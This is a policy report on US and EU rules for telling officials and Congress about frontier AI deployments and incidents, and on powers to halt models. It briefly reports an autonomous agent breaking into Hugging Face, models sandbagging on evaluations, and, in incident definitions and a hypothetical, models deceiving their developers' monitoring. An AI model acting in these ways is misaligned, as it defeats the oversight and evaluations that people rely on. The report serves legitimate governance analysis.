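# Notifying Congress of frontier AI deployments and ordering them halted

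## Who deploys, who is told and who can order a stop

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models, sell access to them and use them for their own engineering. Government agencies also buy them. In 2026, members of the United States Congress introduced several bills that would require developers to tell the government when such a model behaves dangerously. Some would also let an official order a shutdown. The best-known American statute with a similar design is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the President to report to Congress after sending troops into hostilities and to bring them home after a set period unless Congress approves.

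How much of that design carries over to AI depends on who deployed the model. A dispute over halting a federal agency's deployment is between two branches of government, while a dispute over halting a company's is between the government and a private party, and different law applies.

### The terms

A court would have little basis for deciding which systems are "among the most capable", so legislators set numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used in training, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). New York's RAISE Act instead uses the size of the company and applies to frontier developers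 with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither measure would cover a lab that had spent billions on training but had not yet sold anything.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can release a model to the public, release it only to customers it has chosen (limited release), or use it inside the company (internal deployment). Internal deployment is the easiest form for a law to miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent, meaning software that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company had not released. A law triggered by public release would not have applied. Drafters still have to settle whether a test counts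 as "use", but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at least one new proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators examine models before internal as well as external deployment.

A notice duty is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient about a deployment or an incident within a set time. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California already gives them 15 days. Both deadlines start when something has gone wrong, whereas the War Powers deadline starts with the deployment itself, a much more demanding requirement for a company that updates its products every few weeks.

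A halt order is a binding command to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model already in use, or to hold back one that is about to come out. Anthropic came under such an order in June 2026, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it and it had to cut off access to its latest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) mentions this case together with that of OpenAI, which the White House reportedly pressed to narrow its next release. As reported, the OpenAI case involved pressure rather than a binding order, which can have the same effect on users but leaves a court with much less to review.

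### Two chains of notice

When a government agency deploys a model, the executive branch notifies Congress directly. When a company deploys one, the usual design is for the company to notify an agency, which then notifies Congress. Each of these two steps needs its own legal duty, and it is easy to write the first and forget the second. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Unless a law also requires the agency to pass those reports on, Congress learns of an incident only if the agency chooses to share it or the press reports it.

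The military comparison fits government AI deployments fairly well. Under the War Powers Resolution, the President commands the forces, files the report and has to bring the troops home. Congress pays for the forces and has the constitutional power to declare war. Most of this also holds for a federal agency's AI model, since the President can tell the agency to switch it off and Congress can refuse to fund it.

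War powers law is a poor fit for private companies. The President can order a battalion to stop, but he needs a law that gives him the power to stop a private firm, and the firm can sue. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a libertarian paper on the coming session, argues that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. It warns that officials with a free hand could use shutdowns against companies whose models produce content they dislike. That worry has no real counterpart in war powers law, since a battalion has no free-speech claim to stay where it is.

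The government buys much of its AI from contractors, so if an agency will not tell Congress what a model is doing, a committee would naturally ask the company that supplied it. Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes that harder. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House at once of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) reports that companies that do not comply risk losing their contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that the order reaches tens of thousands of businesses, and that in the same week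 the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is. An executive order cannot cancel a duty that a statute imposes, so a notice law would put contractors in a stronger legal position than a committee's letter does. The White House would probably invoke executive privilege (the President's claim to keep internal deliberations confidential) against the statute too.

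A notification requirement must name a recipient, and Congress has no single body for AI. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes responsibility for AI as spread across committees that rarely act together. The incoming leadership has not settled whether to create a single body. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

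### How Congress makes a rule that binds

Congress has to pass a law to require a company to give notice or to give an official the power to halt a model. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, each by a simple majority, but opponents in the Senate can use the filibuster to keep most bills from reaching a vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The bill then becomes law if the President signs it, or if he vetoes it and two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again.

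Congress can make law by bill or by joint resolution. The difference is mostly custom, since both go to the President and have the same force once enacted. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the President and lacks the force of law. Congress uses concurrent resolutions for internal matters, such as adjournments and the outline of the budget, and to state opinions. Some statutes once let Congress cancel executive actions by concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*.

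Simple majorities in both houses could pass a concurrent resolution saying that a particular AI model should go offline, but nobody would have to obey it. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to stop the model against the President's wishes.

### Federal law on 4 December 2026

No federal statute yet requires AI developers, as developers, to notify Congress of a deployment or an incident, and none written for frontier AI lets an official halt a model. An absence is hard to prove, but specialists agree on this one. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no single federal law was aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no reporting system generally required them to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discovered it. In November, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still listed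 the federal proposals on incident reporting and shutdown as unenacted in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules. Hashim and his colleagues, writing on 4 December, describe three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but all three are still proposals and one is only a discussion draft.

The annual defence policy bill, which Congress usually passes in December, tends to collect unrelated provisions. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the bill in November, and Lau and colleagues report a push to add export limits on AI chips.

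The qualification "written for frontier AI" matters because officials can use laws that Congress passed for other purposes against some models, as the Commerce Department showed in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that both June restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Federal officials can therefore already stop a model in some circumstances, but on legal grounds that have little to do with what makes it dangerous.

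Agencies also learn a fair amount without any statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. The framework was confidential, so a group of advocates wrote to the President in September asking to see it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). California and New York have laws that require reports, but only to state offices. None of these arrangements requires developers to notify Congress.

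### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term where legally possible and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, as do other accounts.

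Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. It pays special attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure problems get fixed. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord does not prescribe a single testing method.

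For two months the accord had no public timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and signatories agreed on when they met on 3 December. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too.

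Under this arrangement, reports go up through the company no further than its board. Business Standard's account includes no duty to notify an agency or Congress, and no official who can order a model shut down. A signatory also breaks no law merely by withdrawing. The Federal Trade Commission might take an interest, because it can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems, as Merken and Scarcella point out. But that remedy is for misleading the public and comes after the fact.

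### A Democratic Congress and a President who says no

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, but Republicans control them until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced, so Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a vote on it in December.

The Democratic majorities are comfortable for ordinary business but far too small to override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put them at 259 to 173 or better in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto, with everyone voting, takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

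Trump has given Democrats good reason to expect a veto. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) recalls that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. He has been less troubled by restraints that his own officials apply and lift as they see fit than by those Congress would write. In June, for example, his administration took Anthropic's newest models out of service.

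He may still bargain. Giella calls AI one of the few policy areas with support in both parties, and AP notes that the accord he signed leaves open the possibility of regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act each have a Republican co-sponsor. But two Republicans are far fewer than the 11 senators needed, and AP found no clear consensus even on which ideas belong in a final bill.

Congress can take some actions without the president's signature. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, sums up the new majority's position: "Congress can investigate, fund, delay, and decline". From January, Democratic chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas on the voluntary reviews of frontier models and on the use of AI in national security. They can also withhold money, since agencies cannot spend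 what Congress has not appropriated. This gives Congress leverage over a model that an agency runs, but OpenAI needs no appropriation to keep its own models running.

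## What developers must report, when and to whom

A company's duty to give notice has five parts: what triggers it, the deadline, what the notice must contain, who receives it and the penalty for not complying. California's reporting law is already in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for companies, including American ones, that sell their models in the EU. The US federal government still only asks developers to cooperate, through an executive order.

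### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The 2 June order behind the voluntary reviews is Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations and a framework for the reviews. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results of the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the review framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

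The access lasts "up to 30 days", so a developer that offers three days is still within the framework. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, who may get the model weeks before the public does. Officials can therefore see a model more than 30 days before its public release, if the developer lets them.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits what agencies can do under the framework, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers that other laws give them. Section 3(c) therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic later that month. An executive order also could not stop Congress from creating a licence by statute.

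The order contains no duty to report incidents, no penalty and no role for Congress. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that federal systems full of sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for hackers, a risk that applies to mandatory reporting as well.

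### What a company must publish at release

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold.

All three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

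These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

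The transparency report gives the public some information about the model, but it gives officials no time to act before the release, because a company can publish the report at the same time as the model. Legislators who want to read it have to look on the company's website, like anyone else.

New York also requires registration. Under the text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer that operates without one can be penalized $1,000 a day. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and includes no information about the model.

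### Models that stay inside the company

The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that runs a new model only for its own staff has not deployed it, so it owes no transparency report.

Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing, while New York's office must agree to any change.

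Three months is a long time for a model that may be writing code or running experiments from its first day. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes monitoring frontier labs roughly as regulators monitor banks, points out that internal deployments often come before external ones and involve the most capable versions. Mehta considers them among the least governed uses of AI. He also notes that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre, the two offices he would put in charge of reports, has a mandate to require them.

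The quarterly duty also applies only when there is an assessment to summarise, so a company that has not yet assessed a model has nothing to send. The laws partly address this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, including those from internal use. (An early text of the Illinois bill delays the framework until 2028.) But each company writes its own framework, so it has a good deal of control over when it assesses a model.

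### What counts as an incident

Incident duties cover internal models as well as released ones. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed version, a text of the bill from before final passage:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
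- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

A serious cyberattack by an AI agent could fall outside all three laws. An agent might break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, without physically hurting anyone. The first and third definitions require death or injury, and the second appears to require harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report such a break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

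California requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish. The engrossed Illinois text uses the same standard. In a statement after the governor signed the bill, the Illinois Senate Democrats confirmed the 72-hour limit and said that reports go to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.

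If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A New York developer that does so must still file with the state office within 72 hours, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The report can be very brief. On the state forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The forms do not have to cover whether the model is still running, how many copies exist or what the company has done to contain it, which an official deciding on a halt would want to know first. New York's office can use its rulemaking power to ask for more.

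### What it costs to stay silent

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, lists the same amounts for Illinois. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

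California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can face the states' civil penalties for failing to report.

A company that conceals an incident still faces legal risk beyond these fines. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled people about its safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether an AI provider's safeguards were adequate. The allegations it recounts do not include a missed reporting deadline.

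### Europe starts the clock earlier

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 52 then requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the EU threshold or of the developer learning that it will, whichever comes first. Developers usually plan how much computing they will use before training begins, so the Commission can learn of a model months before anyone can use it.

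Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Mehta describes as putting these obligations into practice, was ready in July 2025. It gave the companies that sign it between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the American states. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. But the duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and Mehta notes that purely internal tools never intended for sale remain largely outside the Act.

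No individual report has to go to the European Parliament, but its members can see which models the Commission has identified as having systemic risk, because the Commission publishes a list.

### Two federal proposals

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the secretary of commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would then have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

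Unlike state laws and most federal proposals, the bill requires the agency to tell legislators quickly. It also covers dangerous capabilities before they have hurt anyone. Its main weakness is that it leaves so much to the Commerce Department, which would decide which models are covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. A department that did not want Congress involved could set the thresholds high. Moran's office describes the consultation as a way to reflect technical realities and avoid unnecessary burdens on the industry.

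The bill could also change which reports the states receive. California and New York may both let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. Davis Polk, a law firm, noted in its analysis of New York's law that no such federal rule existed yet. Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report, compared with 15 in California and 72 hours in New York, so on timing alone California could accept the federal rule and New York probably could not. California, unlike New York, does not require copies of the federal reports that replace its own, so it could lose direct notice altogether.

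A separate Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to frontier models 45 days before release. An objection blocked it on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. If the 45 days were a condition of release, the bill would work much like a notify-and-wait statute, which requires notice before an act and forbids the act until a set period has passed. None of the state laws has a waiting period, and the one in Executive Order 14409 is optional.

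### When legislators find out

In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may choose to send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The engrossed Illinois text gives the same choice to the attorney general and the emergency agency. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities".

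Legislators are guaranteed only an annual report. California's goes to the Legislature and the governor, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's starts a year later and goes to the governor and four legislators in each house: the majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of one technology committee. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the first report is due by 1 January 2029.

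These reports combine incidents and omit the companies' names. A committee could use them to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not to identify which company to call to a hearing. The original reports are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists cannot use such requests to identify the companies either.

The state laws may also cover less when the federal government is the customer. All three definitions of catastrophic risk exclude the federal government's lawful activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Davis Polk also notes that Executive Order 14365, which Trump issued in December 2025, raised the possibility of federal lawsuits against state AI laws. If a court struck down the state reporting duties, Congress would lose the chance of a state forwarding it a report.

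### What each trigger misses

**Training compute** is a convenient threshold because companies can usually work out in advance whether they will cross it. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Without adding to the training compute, a developer can make an existing model more capable by connecting it to better tools, giving it more time to work on each problem or letting it act with less supervision. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which acknowledges that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year.

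The laws cover a "substantially modified" model, but a large developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. The developer therefore has an incentive to set a high threshold.

**Revenue** is easier to check than compute but is a poor measure of danger. New York's law places some duties on developers below its $500 million revenue threshold, although The Paypers gives that figure as the threshold for the whole law. A lab with no revenue still has to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents if its model meets the compute threshold. It is exempt from the detailed risk summaries, the quarterly reports on internal use and the civil penalties. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become "large" until 2028.

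**Capability** comes closest to what legislators care about, but it is the hardest to measure. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens could fall outside it. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't easily check how officials apply it. Mehta also cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. A model that hid a dangerous skill this way would not trigger a duty that depends on its score.

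Mehta proposes a measure that also takes account of how a company uses a model. He calls it Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. If a company gives an existing model more freedom to act, raising A from 0.2 to 0.8, the model's ECAR quadruples without further training. A duty based on ECAR could therefore require a new notice when a company expands a model's role, even if the company uses the model only internally.

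The formula gives models in isolated tests a score near zero, however capable they are, because their reach is close to zero. The Hugging Face breach began in such a setting. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for highly capable models, so that a sandboxed one never counts as risk-free. But A and R would still be estimates, and a company would have a reason to argue for low ones. Mehta proposes testing the scheme as a voluntary pilot first.

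### A release on 1 March and an incident on 10 March

A hypothetical large developer operates in California, New York and Illinois and sells its models in Europe. Its new model passes 10²⁵ training operations on 2 November 2026 and later passes 10²⁶. Staff start using the model on 4 January 2027, just after the company sends its quarterly summaries to the states. The company gives trusted partners access on 8 February and releases the model to the public on 1 March. Its next quarterly summaries are due on 31 March.

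In this example, engineers discover at noon on 10 March that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger. The table shows the latest date each recipient would learn of this under the rules in force, using the engrossed text for Illinois, except for federal agencies, where it shows the earliest date under the voluntary framework.

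| Date | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | European Commission | The model has crossed the EU threshold |
| 9 January 2027 | Federal agencies, if the company volunteers and the model qualifies | What they can find out by testing the model |
| 1 March 2027 | The public, including legislators | The transparency report and risk summaries |
| 13 March 2027 | New York's office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | A short incident report |
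| 25 March 2027 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A short incident report |
| 31 March 2027 | State offices in all three states | A summary of any risk assessment for internal use |
| 1 January 2028 | California's Legislature; eight New York legislators; both governors | Anonymised incident information |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois's General Assembly and governor | Anonymised incident information |

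The company uses the model internally for eight weeks, from 4 January to 1 March, and no American law requires it to tell an official about that model during this time. The summary of internal risks arrives a month after the public release and three weeks after the incident. It could arrive earlier under a different reporting schedule, but the company helps set that schedule.

The Commission might not receive an incident report, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and this deception has not yet harmed anyone. If the engineers had discovered an imminent threat to someone's life, any of the three state laws would have required the company to alert an appropriate authority by noon on 11 March.

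Congress does not appear in the table. A state official could forward a report to Washington, or the company could volunteer one, but neither has to. If Moran's bill were law and covered the model, the Commerce Department would hear of the incident by 17 March. Congressional leaders and committee chairs would hear by 19 March if the department considered it one of the most serious incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security might not receive its report until 25 March. The Senate's AI Safety Board would have had access to the model from 15 January, eleven days after the company's staff began using it.

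## Notice of the government's own AI deployments

The military and the intelligence agencies are already legally required to tell Congress about some of their uses of AI. But Congress wrote these laws with spies, raids and cyberattacks in mind, and the reporting deadlines depend on the kind of operation. None of the laws requires an agency to report just because it has started using a new model.

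Much of the current military use falls outside them for that reason. MeriTalk reports a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that American forces use AI tools to sift battlefield data in the conflict with Iran. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the Pentagon has also used a lot of AI to plan strikes there. Congress may be entitled to hear about a strike but not about a model's role in choosing the target.

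### Covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must first approve a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, he can put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after deciding. A separate section bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that these rules cover cyber capabilities used in a covert action, so they would also apply to an AI agent that broke into foreign networks as part of one.

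The President must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he can tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give these eight his reasons in writing. The other committee members receive a general description of the restricted finding.

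After 180 days the President must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new notice law, states that the full committees must hear everything within a "bounded period". The statute contains no such limit, because the President can keep renewing the restriction of notice to the eight. He can also skip advance notice, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains why he waited.

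A finding does not have to mention AI. It must name the government agencies taking part and any outside party that is not under contract to the government or otherwise subject to its policies, so it need not name a company that supplies a model under contract. The President must also report any "significant change" to an approved action. Replacing human operators with an autonomous agent could well count, particularly if it put lives at risk, but the President is the first to judge whether a change is significant. The committees can ask agencies for more information if legislators know enough to ask, and the agencies must then provide it, subject to the protection of sensitive sources and methods.

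### Military operations and cyberattacks

The Pentagon reports to different legislators, the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of each house. Under section 130f of title 10, the defence secretary must notify them in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation", according to Counsel Stack's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*. Malik and colleagues describe this category as centred on operations to kill or capture specific people. The duty therefore depends on the target rather than the technology. A strike on a named militia leader would require notice whether or not AI planned it, while an AI-planned strike on a radar station might not. The War Powers Resolution separately requires a 48-hour report on sending forces into hostilities.

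Secret military cyber operations are exempt from the covert-action rules because section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code classes them as "traditional military activity". Under section 484, senior defence officials brief the defence committees every quarter on all the previous quarter's offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. The briefings must cover operations by each military command and any new presidential directives or delegations of authority. A committee could therefore learn that the President had let commanders launch cyberattacks without asking him, but possibly not until months later.

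Malik and colleagues conclude that US law requires notice within two days of a single strike on a named person, but lets the Pentagon cover three months of cyberattacks in one briefing. They are wrong about the most serious operations because they overlook two other sections of the U.S. Code.

The first, section 395, requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The operation must be aimed at a terrorist group or a country that US forces are not fighting, or not fighting openly. It must also carry at least a medium risk of collateral effects, political retaliation, unwanted detection or intelligence loss, although the defence secretary can include other operations. Congress passed this rule in 2017, and section 394, which the paper cites, refers to it.

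Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, provided a military department has approved it for that use under international law. The rule also applies in an acknowledged war. It was presumably written for purpose-built attack software, and the text does not make clear whether a general-purpose model that plans and carries out an intrusion would count.

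These two rules considerably weaken the paper's claim of a gap, but part of the claim still holds. Neither rule requires notice to Congress before an attack. The Pentagon makes the risk estimates that bring an operation under section 395, so it has some control over what it must report. It may also be unclear when the 48 hours begin if an operation uses an autonomous agent. Section 395 counts from "following such operation", which is clear enough for an attack that lasts an hour. But if an agent spends six months inside a foreign network, the Pentagon could argue that the operation has not finished and no notice is due.

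Suppose the government authorises an AI agent on 1 June to disrupt a foreign power grid, and the agent starts on 8 June and finishes on 20 June. The deadline for notifying Congress depends on who runs the operation and under which law. Here the 48 hours run from the end of the operation, so notice is due by 22 June.

| How the government runs the agent | When Congress must hear | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
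| Covert action, with normal notice | Before 8 June | Both intelligence committees |
| Covert action, with restricted notice | Before 8 June | The Gang of Eight |
| Covert action, without advance notice | "In a timely fashion" | Both intelligence committees |
| Military operation under section 395 or 396 | 22 June | The defence committees |
| Military operation outside both sections | A quarterly briefing after 30 June | The defence committees |

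### Autonomous weapons and the 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Congress has imposed at least two reporting requirements on the subject. Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. These reports don't give legislators notice that a commander is about to use one of the weapons.

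The directive also barely covers software that recommends targets but leaves the attack to people. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI that materially influences decisions about using force, including operational planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Clark called this a "big change". If the Pentagon issued the guidelines by rewriting the directive, section 251 would require it to send Congress the new policy, but Congress would still not receive a notice for each new targeting model.

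The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, from development and testing to operation. The article doesn't mention any duty to pass the reports on to Congress. Legislators would need a separate rule to be sure of seeing them, as they would with company reports to a federal agency. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House committee's version would also speed up deployment through a framework for authorising AI models and getting them running on the department's platforms.

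*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. MeriTalk summarises separate bills from three other Senate Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin's, which would ban autonomous lethal strikes without human authorisation, and Kirsten Gillibrand's, which would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

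Adam Schiff's HALO Act would create the most evidence that Congress could use. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how it selected targets and made decisions, so that people could review an attack afterwards. It would also have to conduct a formal review before fielding an AI weapon and again after any significant modification. A committee investigating a bad strike could ask for those records and reviews, but it would first have to find out about the strike.

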